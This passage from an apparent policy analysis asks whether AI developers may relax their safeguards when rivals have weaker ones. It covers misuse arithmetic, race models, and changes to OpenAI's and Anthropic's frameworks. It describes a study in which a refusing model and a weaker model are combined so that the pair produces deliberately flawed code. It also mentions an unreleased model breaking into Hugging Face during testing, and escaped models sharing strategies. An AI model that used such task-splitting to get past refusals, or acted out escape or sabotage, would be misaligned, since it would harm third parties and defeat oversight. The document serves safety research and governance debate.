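The exercise therefore showed how the models tended to behave under difficult questioning. It did not measure the full set of safeguards on either company's products, and it was not designed to establish whether a model had crossed a threshold for severe harm. The two companies were also cooperating, whereas a developer whose safeguards are in dispute would have little reason to switch off its filters to help a competitor show that those safeguards are weak.

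The Frontier Model Forum has suggested that developers share enough information about their safeguards, publicly or privately, for others to compare standards. This would help a company assess rivals that take part. If a rival doesn't, the company can sometimes still show that the rival's model has almost no protection, as the government testers did with Kimi K3. Ranking two well-protected models is much harder, and competitive pressure may bias a company's judgement when the ranking is close.

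### Would attackers have used the rival's model anyway?

Even if a company has confirmed that a rival's model is equally capable and less protected, misuse will stay at the same level only if attackers also know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. They reach these judgements by reasoning about how attackers might behave, without data on what attackers do.

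Attackers may not know that a model is dangerous, because its developer may not advertise this. They might turn to the best-known product instead of the least protected one. Switching may also be hard for someone who already relies on one service, especially if the alternative is an open-weight model they would have to run themselves.

An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose 100 people are trying to carry out an attack with help from AI. Sixty use the rival's poorly guarded model and succeed 2% of the time. The other 40 use the guarded model and succeed 0.2% of the time. The expected number of successful attacks is:

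60 × 0.02 + 40 × 0.002 = 1.28

If the careful company lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, each of the 100 people has a 2% chance of success. The expected number of successes rises by 56% to 2.0, even though the rival's model was already available. If all 100 had already switched to the rival's model, the expected number would be 2.0 before and after, and the argument would be right.

If there are *N* would-be attackers, a share *s* of them still use the guarded model, and weakening its safeguards raises their chance of success from *p* to *q*, the expected number of successes rises by *N* × *s* × (*q* − *p*). A rival's release makes this increase smaller only by reducing *s*. The table below shows the results for different numbers of attackers still using the guarded model. Because OpenAI's clause would not allow the company to match the rival's weaker safeguards, the table also includes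 a partial reduction in safeguards, after which attackers on the guarded model succeed 1% of the time.

| Attackers still using the guarded model | Expected successes now | After a partial reduction | After matching the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.38 | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| 40 | 1.28 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 1.64 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.91 | 1.95 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The top row resembles a market leader that cites an obscure competitor to justify weakening its safeguards. Matching that competitor would multiply the expected number of attacks by more than five. Even the partial reduction would nearly triple it, so the total can rise even if the company stays stricter than its rival. When only five attackers remain on the guarded model, the partial reduction adds 0.04 expected attacks. A company could fairly say that this is not a meaningful increase, although similar decisions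 by many companies would add up.

The example leaves out some factors that could change the size of the increase. A famous product with weaker safeguards might attract people who would otherwise never have attempted an attack, which would make the increase larger. The increase would be smaller if the attackers who remain on the guarded model are the least skilled, since they might fail even with its full help.

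OpenAI has promised to announce any reduction in its safeguards. To justify the change, it would probably have to tell the public that another developer's model was dangerous and badly protected. Attackers who had not known about that model would then learn of it, and some would switch to it. OpenAI's own safeguards would matter less afterwards, but only because the announcement had helped send attackers to the other model.

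A company could learn something from its own records about whether attackers switch to a rival's model. If attempts to get past its safeguards continue at the same rate after the rival's release, many attackers have evidently not switched. A fall in attempts would be harder to interpret, since attackers might have switched or become better at hiding. The company also couldn't count attackers using an open-weight model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that even the developer can't observe or trace the model's use once the weights are public.

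### What if attackers combine the two models?

The discussion so far has assumed that each attacker uses only one model. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested what happens when an attacker uses two. Many harmful tasks contain a difficult part that looks harmless and an easy part that looks harmful. The attacker can give the difficult part to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy part to a weaker model that rarely refuses.

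In their first experiment, the researchers tried to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw, which an attacker might slip into a shared software project. They used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, for 300 cases. Their prompt asked Claude 3 Opus to solve the problem and didn't mention the flaw. They then asked Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to edit the flaw into Claude's answer.

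Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, because it refused. Llama 2 70B alone succeeded in 2% of cases when it tried the whole task at once, and in 3.3% when it did the two parts separately. Together the two models succeeded in 42.7%. Since splitting the task barely helped Llama alone, nearly all the improvement came from Claude's cleaner code.

The size of the effect varied with the weaker model. Mistral 7B, another open-weight model, rose from 24.3% alone to 49.7% with Claude 3 Opus. Llama 2 13B reached only 4% with Claude 3 Opus.

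Another of their experiments used 130 hacking tasks that would be harder to divide by hand. For each one, the weaker model invented three related but harmless tasks, Claude 3 Opus solved them, and the weaker model used the solutions as examples when it attempted the original task. The open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B solved 14 of the 130 tasks alone and 28 with Claude's help.

A less dramatic result from this experiment is closer to the situation in the competitor clauses, where the two models are about equally capable. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude model in the study, solved at most 14 tasks alone, the same number as Mixtral, but together they solved 23. The difference is small enough that chance could explain part of it, but it suggests that two models with equal scores can still have different strengths.

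Jones and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in 2025. Their evidence is limited because GPT-4 graded the code, Claude wrote the problems, and the models are now old. The researchers did not study biological weapons, and they acknowledge that better jailbreaks might have outperformed combining models on some tasks. Still, only very large grading errors could account for the whole increase from 3% to 43%.

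Williams and colleagues cite this work as a reason to expect more harm if a company lowers its safeguards. The experiments support that only indirectly, because Jones and colleagues never tested the effect of weakening the stronger model's safeguards. In the successful combinations, nobody asked Claude for harmful code, so its refusals gave no protection. A supporter of the competitor clauses could argue that this shows such refusals give little protection once a weak alternative exists.

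But the experiments count against the idea that a rival's release makes a company's own model matter less. Claude became useful to an attacker because a model that seldom refused was available to complete the task. On this evidence, a rival's careless release can increase the risk from a company's model even if that model doesn't change. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing their models after release, because attackers can combine each new model with existing ones. If those tests find a problem, refusals will do little to fix it, and the company may need to monitor accounts more closely or restrict access further.

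### Do accidents and loss of control follow the same logic?

The argument assumes that people who want to do harm will go to the least protected model. But accidents happen to people who are not looking for a badly protected model, so a rival's weak safeguards do not shift those harms to the rival's model. Williams and colleagues' examples of such accidents are bad health advice, help with suicide attempts, and harm to users' mental health.

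Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two products have ten million users each. Each year, the badly protected one seriously harms five users per million and the well-protected one harms one per million, for a total of 60 people. If the second company copies the first company's safeguards, the total rises to 100, and the rival's poor record does nothing to offset the 40 additional cases. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about aviation, where it is hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline reduce safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

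OpenAI could not use its clause to relax protections against most of these harms, because the clause covers only the three areas in its framework. The objection is therefore stronger against the general principle than against OpenAI's version of it.

Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and people can't stop it, is closer to what the frameworks cover. Suppose two badly safeguarded models each have a 1% chance of causing such an event, and the two chances are independent. The chance of at least one event is:

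1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%

If good safeguards had reduced the second model's chance to 0.1%, the combined chance would have been about 1.1%. The second company would raise that total by about 80% if it lowered its safeguards to the rival's level.

The two chances may not be independent. Developers who use similar training methods could produce models that fail in the same circumstances. In the extreme case, both models would fail together or neither would, and the chance of at least one event would stay at 1%. To show that its release added no risk, a company would need to know that its model would fail only when the rival's did, which seems far beyond what anyone can establish. The models could also interact in ways that push the total above 2%. Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies.

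All these percentages are illustrative because the real ones cannot be estimated reliably, but the point does not depend on them. One of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during testing in 2026, and weak safeguards at another company would not have made that break-in less harmful.

### When is the argument strongest?

The case for lowering safeguards is strongest when an equally capable open-weight model is already widely used and the danger is misuse. A company can download such a model, remove its tendency to refuse, and measure its abilities directly. The company also has fewer hidden protections to account for, because the developer does not control the copies that people run themselves. If most attackers have moved to the open-weight model, the situation is close to the bottom rows of the table. In 2025, OpenAI compared its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, with existing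 open-weight models.

Even then, not everyone who can download a model can use it. Tse and colleagues say that the largest open-weight models require substantial computing power and expertise, and conclude that the risk of misuse at the frontier is concentrated among well-resourced actors. One of the two organisations behind their framework, the Chinese developer Z.AI, releases open-weight models itself. In biology, OpenAI's High threshold concerns help for novices, who are among the people least likely to be able to run such a model. A closed chat service with weak safeguards could therefore help many people who could not have used the open-weight model.

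This obstacle may not last. Tse and colleagues point out that one person can remove a model's safeguards and pass the altered version to many others. In its account of AISI's work on cyber capabilities, The Decoder reported that open-weight models are also much cheaper to run than the leading closed ones. A company relying on the argument would need to show that the attackers it worries about can use the open-weight model in practice.

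How soon an open-weight equivalent appears depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025.

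The gap between open-weight and closed models has narrowed in cybersecurity. The open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In June, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, gave a similar estimate of five to seven months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

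These figures are too uncertain for a company to set a date for relaxing its safeguards. If AISI's range held for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, an open-weight model with similar cyber abilities would appear between January and April 2027. But Kimi K3's results suggest that open-weight models can remain well behind on the hardest attacks while catching up elsewhere. Neither Epoch AI's general index nor AISI's cyber tests measure the lag in biology.

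Because of the lag, a leading developer's newest model has no open-weight equal on the day it comes out, so the developer can't use the argument to justify launching it with weaker safeguards. The argument might apply to the same model half a year later, or to a slower company whose new model is no better than one people can already download.

Until an equivalent appears, strong safeguards keep the new ability away from many attackers and give defenders time to find and repair flaws. The Decoder reported AISI's warning that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare. A company that lowered its safeguards at launch because it expected an open-weight equivalent within months would leave defenders none of that time.

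## Should a company keep stricter safeguards when rivals do not?

A company could accept that lowering its safeguards would add some risk and still argue for doing so, because it might otherwise lose its place among the leading developers. Williams and colleagues point out that none of the frameworks gives this as a reason for a competitor clause, but they think it may still influence companies, since safeguards take time and money.

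### The case for flexibility

OpenAI's new monitoring had a compute overhead of about 20%, The Next Web reported in August 2026. A rival without it could use that computing power to train models or serve customers. In November, OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It had paused some internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

A company that falls behind earns less to spend on safety research, has weaker models to study, and has less influence over the rules that governments and industry bodies write. If its customers move to a less careful company, more of the world's AI use happens under weaker safeguards.

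Keeping strict safeguards could lead to more misuse overall than relaxing them somewhat, if strictness drives customers to a less careful rival. In an invented example, two companies each have half the market, and misuse attempts are proportional to market share. The careful company blocks 95% of attempts and the other blocks 60%, so 22.5 of every 100 attempts get through. If strict safeguards reduce the careful company's share to a fifth of the market, 33 get through. If it instead relaxes to blocking 85% and keeps its half, 27.5 get through.

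Supporters of flexibility can also argue that an unconditional promise reassures nobody if staff, investors and rivals all expect the company to give way once it starts losing customers. The company would then give way in a hurry and without rules, whereas a written exception sets terms in advance. OpenAI's exception includes a public announcement. A company may also promise more if it knows it has a way out.

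### The case for holding firm

If companies base their safeguards on those of their rivals, the least careful developer sets the standard for all. Williams and colleagues warn that if one company lowers its safeguards, many others could lower theirs at about the same time, each afraid of being last. OpenAI says its clause should avoid this race to the bottom.

A company that keeps stricter safeguards than its rivals shows customers, officials and employees at other companies that a developer can do so and stay in business. A careless rival then can't claim that every developer does what it does. If the stricter company lowers its safeguards to match, officials looking for normal industry practice will find only the lower standard.

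The market share example also depends on how many customers leave. With those numbers, relaxing to 85% reduces misuse only if the company would have lost more than about 14 percentage points of the market by staying strict. Most customers never ask for help with pathogens or cyberattacks. They may notice delays, higher prices and mistaken refusals, but a company can often reduce those without weakening its protection against serious misuse.

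The argument about influence has a different weakness, since a company can repeat it at every release. If it lowers its safeguards this year to stay in the lead, it will face the same pressure next year. At some point it has to use its influence by holding to a standard even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. The argument is also weak for a company that is well ahead, because a slower rival's careless release doesn't threaten its position.

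A company can make a promise more credible by ensuring that it would face consequences for breaking it. For example, it could support a law that also binds its rivals, or give an outside body the power to object.

Williams and colleagues suggest that companies known for safety could also earn a "trust premium" with customers, partners and job applicants, gain more say over future regulation, and suffer less damage to their reputation after an accident. They give no data on the size of these benefits. They also see a legal risk in lowering safeguards, because a company that once recognised a danger and protected against it would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

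*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a simple version of the commercial argument. Developers divide a market in proportion to their speed, but a developer that skips precautions earns nothing if customers find out. Suppose skipping precautions makes a developer 50% faster. Against a careful rival, it would take 60% of the market if customers didn't find out, compared with 50% if it were careful too. If the chance of exposure is above one in six, its expected share falls below 50%, so it would do better by being careful, leaving aside the cost of the precautions.

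A supporter of flexibility would answer that customers have trouble rewarding most safeguards because they are hard to see from outside the company. Customers are also likely to pay the largest premium for measures that protect them, such as preventing leaks of their own data. Competitor clauses mostly concern measures that protect third parties from an attack. A bank choosing an AI supplier has less reason to pay extra for those, unless it fears being associated with a disaster.

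### When does matching keep safeguards high?

Whether a company should keep stricter safeguards depends heavily on what it would gain by being the first to lower them. The table below compares two invented markets. Each pair of numbers gives Company A's result, then Company B's, and higher is better. The markets differ only in what a company gets when its safeguards are weak and its rival's are strict, which is 3 in one market and 5 in the other.

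| Company A | Company B | Market where caution pays | Market where undercutting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Strict | Weak | 1, 3 | 1, 5 |
| Weak | Strict | 3, 1 | 5, 1 |
| Weak | Weak | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Where caution can be profitable, perhaps because large customers drop suppliers with poor protection, companies face what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which each does best by matching the safeguards it expects from its rival. If the rival is strict, a company gets 4 by being strict too and 3 by having weak safeguards. If the rival has weak safeguards, the company gets 2 with weak ones and 1 with strict ones.

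Matching a rival's safeguards works well in this market if the companies can observe each other. Each can safely start with strict safeguards, because it can lower them if the other does. Neither wants to lower them first, since its result would fall from 4 to 3, and then to 2 once its rival responded.

Both companies can still end up with weak safeguards because of what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will stay strict with probability *p*, A can expect 1 + 3*p* from strict safeguards and 2 + *p* from weak ones. A therefore stays strict only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If each company comes to believe that the other will probably lower its safeguards, both will lower them, and both beliefs will prove correct. This can happen without any change in the technology or the customers.

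A published competitor clause could make rivals more or less likely to believe that the company will lower its safeguards. They might read the clause as a sign that the company is preparing to lower them. But if they trust the company never to lower its safeguards first, they have less reason to lower their own.

If a company gains by undercutting its rival, it does better with weak safeguards whatever the rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 against a strict rival, and 2 instead of 1 against a weak one. Both companies therefore choose weak safeguards and get 2, although each would get 4 if both were strict. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a policy of matching the rival can't prevent it if the companies choose only once.

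The threat of matching can deter a company from lowering its safeguards if the companies choose again every month. The first to lower its safeguards gains 1 for each month before its rival responds and loses 2 for each month afterwards. If the rival takes six months to notice and respond, the gain is 6, and three months of losses cancel it out. The threat can therefore work if rivals detect changes quickly and the competition will last a long time. It fails if detection is slow, or if a six-month advantage is enough to win permanently.

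A company is likely to be slow to detect that a rival has lowered its safeguards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in 2026, to its competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. Mistakes make this worse, because if a company lowers its safeguards in the false belief that a rival has done so, the rival will see a real reduction and may follow.

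The table also covers only the companies' own results. An AI company can discipline a rival by threatening to match its weak safeguards, but carrying out the threat exposes the public to more risk. Price competition is different because customers benefit when one shop matches another's price cut.

### Matching upwards

A company can also raise its safeguards after a rival has raised its own, but the competitor clauses provide only for lowering them. Mistakes about a rival do less harm when a company is raising its safeguards, because they lead it to add more protection than necessary rather than remove protection.

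In September 2026, the industry came close to matching a rival's greater caution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of the most capable models so that safety research could catch up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). Cheng (2026) cautioned in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

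Both companies then slowed some of their work, but it is hard to say that either was following the other. InfoCom reported that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said it had decided this independently of any security incidents. OpenAI paused after a series of security incidents, which would have given it reason to stop regardless of what Anthropic did. These steps also concerned the pace of development more than the safeguards on released products.

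*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards required before each step up. In the market where companies benefit from caution, such an agreement could help by giving each company a reason to expect strict safeguards from the others. Where companies benefit from undercutting rivals, each would still gain by breaking the agreement, so the agreement would need enforcement.

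### What race models predict

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to create the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

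A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*, and each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it. It also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster in the one case in *n* that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when:

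*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives a value above 1, teams choose complete safety. The table applies this formula, and the ones Armstrong and colleagues derived for better-informed teams, to a case where *μ* is 1. At that value, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no capability is known | If each team knows its own | If all know everyone's |
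|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, ignorance is the safest condition. In all these cases, adding teams makes a disaster more likely, and reducing enmity makes it less likely. Teams take fewer risks when capability matters much more than risk-taking (a high *μ*). Adding teams can then reduce the danger, provided each team knows only its own capability.

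The result about information is a problem for competitor clauses, because a company has to study its rivals' capabilities before it can use one. But the teams in the model choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that adding uncertain information, different levels of enmity and gradual moves would refine the model. The model also has a single winner and no customers who might prefer a safer product, so it fits a race to build one decisive system better than a market in which several companies release similar models every few months.

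The economists Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-maximising firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while knowledge about safety advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, holding back is a stable outcome and racing at full speed is not. For risks in between, either outcome can be stable, so under the same circumstances the firms could race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.

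Information has the opposite effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If firms can hide their progress until deployment, holding back becomes harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival reacts. Firms in this model can use knowledge of a rival's progress to respond, whereas a team in *Racing to the Precipice* can use knowledge of a rival's capability only to judge how much risk it needs to take. Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide on this point because AI companies release models repeatedly and watch each other closely, although its firms compete on speed and don't choose how well to protect their products.

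*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that if a catastrophe would hurt every competitor equally, a greater danger widens the range of conditions in which they deploy early despite an expected loss. This is because the shared harm cancels out when each competitor compares moving first with waiting. The result assumes a large prize for the winner and little for anyone who comes later, whereas both of Fudenberg and Koh's firms continue to earn money if they hold back together. Whether danger makes companies careful may therefore depend on whether coming second is still worthwhile. Several AI companies earn large revenues at the same time, which suggests that it is, at least for now.

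*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers some support for competitor clauses. In its model, three competing labs get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power each lab may use for research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less.

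Gan's percentages are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the strength of competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The model also leaves customers out of the labs' final reward, so it could not show a commercial benefit from safety even if one existed. One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, but it does slow the lab's rivals somewhat.

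### What happens when people play the game?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They analysed the choices of 338 people, recruited online and matched in pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in every round, whatever the other player did:

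| Your choice | Your payoff if the other plays Safe | Your payoff if the other plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front won a prize of 100, or both players shared it if they were level. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

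The predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. People in the 90% group played Unsafe about as often as people in the 60% group, and a measure of their attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that a player was more likely to choose Unsafe if the opponent had just done so. For a player who was level and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were then about 1.8 times as high. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but this result was weaker and depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

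The experiment gives some support to the fear that careless behaviour spreads. It also offers some hope that rivals will match stricter safeguards, because players were more likely to switch to Safe after an opponent had played Safe. But these patterns came from exploratory analysis, and the researchers warn against reading them as cause and effect. The rules also explain part of the result, since a player who had fallen behind could catch up only by playing Unsafe. In the game, the risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm other people. The game also had no customers to reward the safer player.

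In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game and versions of it with up to five players. The models had no common strategy. Some could recall the rules but lost track of the state of the race, so their choices are weak evidence of how companies would behave.

### Is "more protective" enough?

OpenAI's clause requires it to keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, so matching them is not enough. Suppose a rival blocks 60% of misuse attempts, and OpenAI weakens its safeguards so that they block 65% instead of 95%. OpenAI would still meet this condition, but seven times as many attempts would get through.

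The difference from the rival shrinks further if attackers try more than once. The last column below assumes five attempts, each with the same independent chance of success.

| | Attempts blocked | Successes per 1,000 attempts | Chance of at least one success in five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI before the change | 95% | 50 | 23% |
| OpenAI after the change | 65% | 350 | 88% |
| The rival | 60% | 400 | 92% |

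Real attempts aren't independent, and a company that bans suspicious accounts can stop an attacker before the fifth try. But the example shows that the condition guarantees little. A persistent attacker would have almost the same chance of succeeding against OpenAI as against the rival, and OpenAI would still meet the condition if it blocked 61% of attempts.

The separate condition on overall risk could still forbid the change. But OpenAI assesses that risk itself, and if its assessment is wrong, staying more protective than the rival adds little protection.

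Requiring a company to keep stricter safeguards than its rivals helps in one situation. If two companies both adopted OpenAI's clause and measured safeguards in the same way, they could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to remain stricter than the other. If they measured differently, each might honestly believe its own safeguards were stronger, and both could keep lowering them. A shared test, preferably run by an outside body, would prevent this.

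The condition would also protect more if it limited how far a company could fall below its own earlier standard. For example, if OpenAI could at most double the number of attempts that get through, it would have to block at least 90%, whatever its rivals did.

### How small increases add up

Safeguards can also weaken without any dramatic step. Suppose a company lowers its safeguards ten times, and each time raises the risk by 5% compared with the level just before. After the tenth change, the risk is:

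1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times the original level

That is a rise of 63%, although no single change raised the risk by more than 5%. The result is the same if ten companies in turn each make one change that raises the total risk by 5%. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" effect, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating. It is a form of the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum described.

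The increases compound because each company treats the latest level of risk as normal. If each of ten changes instead added 5% of the original level, the total would rise by 50%. A fixed starting point makes the accumulation easier to see and to stop. If a rule capped total risk at 10% above its original level, the second 5% increase would break the limit by bringing risk to 10.25% above that level.

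Such a rule needs someone to add up changes across the industry, and companies have no agreed way to measure the total. OpenAI's clause does not require it to count its own earlier adjustments or other companies' when it decides whether a new one is meaningful. Outsiders could count the adjustments OpenAI announces publicly, but they would miss any reductions made through its ordinary safeguard reviews.

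## Why did Anthropic drop its pause commitment in 2026?

Anthropic removed its promise to pause on 24 February 2026, arguing that it could not keep risk low alone and that pausing while rivals continued might make the world less safe. The promise dated from the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2023 the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

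Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) does not include the pause commitment. The company now separates the measures it will take regardless of its rivals' actions from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and it commits unconditionally only to the first set.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI but wrote in their own names, explains that this reverses the starting point. Under the 2024 footnote, Anthropic's default was strong future safeguards, which it could lower if a rival did without them. Its default is now weaker safeguards, and it will adopt the stronger ones only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, including its ASL-3 protections.

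### What Anthropic promises whatever its rivals do

Version 3.0 has four thresholds. For each, Anthropic lists its own plan and its recommendation to the industry. The recommendation is usually that a developer provide a "strong argument" that some kind of catastrophe has not become more likely.

| What the model can do | What Anthropic will do regardless | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
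|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Show that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams to make novel weapons, far more destructive than past catastrophes | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and brief policymakers on the most worrying routes | Show the same for well-resourced attackers, probably with security close to RAND's level 4 |
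| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | Show that the models will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research, including AI research | Pursue security research, log and analyse all critical development work, and test its models' alignment | Show that neither users backed by leading states, nor insiders, nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

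Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard in the first and third rows, though it doesn't guarantee this. The gap between the industry standard and Anthropic's own promises is widest in the other two rows. If a model could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen, Anthropic thinks a developer would probably need security level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND that is meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. For its own model of this kind, Anthropic promises protection at least as strong as it already has.

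Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to meet that higher security standard, then called ASL-4, before going further. But according to Williams and Freund, it had never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards, so the commitment was still incomplete when Anthropic dropped it.

Anthropic also dropped a lower threshold for AI research. Under version 2.2, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Anthropic now only recommends that the industry provide such an explanation, and at a more advanced level of ability.

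### When Anthropic would still delay a model

Version 3.0 has two commitments to delay, both in an appendix about competitors. They cover only models that Anthropic calls "highly capable". In February, it defined these as models that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

One commitment applies if Anthropic has a high-risk model, or will soon have one, and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If a rival catches up before Anthropic can make that argument, Anthropic may go ahead anyway.

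The other applies if Anthropic has "strong evidence that all competitors" that have highly capable models, or will soon have them, can make strong arguments of this kind. Anthropic must then "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and delay until it does.

The table compares the old and new rules for a highly capable model whose safeguards are not ready.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
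|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause | Delay while the lead lasts |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| One close rival is careless | Pause, unless Anthropic uses the footnote | No commitment to delay |
| Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are | Pause | No firm commitment; Anthropic uses its judgement |

One careless rival close behind is enough to release Anthropic from both commitments. Anthropic considers this situation likely and gives it as its reason for rewriting the policy.

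The last row may matter more in practice, because companies know little about each other's safeguards. OpenAI's clause requires it to "rigorously confirm" facts about a rival before it lowers its safeguards, so if it is unsure, they should stay in place. Anthropic needs strong evidence about its rivals before it has any duty to delay, so if it is unsure, it may proceed. Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, sees the appendix mainly as a signal of the company's intentions and doesn't expect it to do much good or much harm.

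The definition of "highly capable" leaves another gap because it covers only AI research. A model might be able to help a team build a novel biological weapon without being able to double the pace of AI progress. Neither commitment would then require a delay, even if Anthropic were years ahead of everyone else. Anthropic would still have to provide the protections in its own plan, but Williams and Freund find it unclear whether it would pause if it could not provide even those.

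### Matching a rival's better safeguards

Unlike OpenAI's clause, version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to make "a significant effort" to match or beat a competitor's safeguard in some cases. This applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that the safeguard reduces one of its priority risks significantly better than its own equivalent, and could achieve the same at similar or lower cost. OpenAI's new monitoring might qualify.

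The duty is modest, since Anthropic does not have to delay a model while it catches up, and a company with a different technical set-up can often argue that a rival's method would cost it more. Anthropic also has to learn about a safeguard before it can match it, so the duty works best for safeguards that rivals describe in public. Williams and Freund still consider the duty a valuable addition and would like other companies to copy it.

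### Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap

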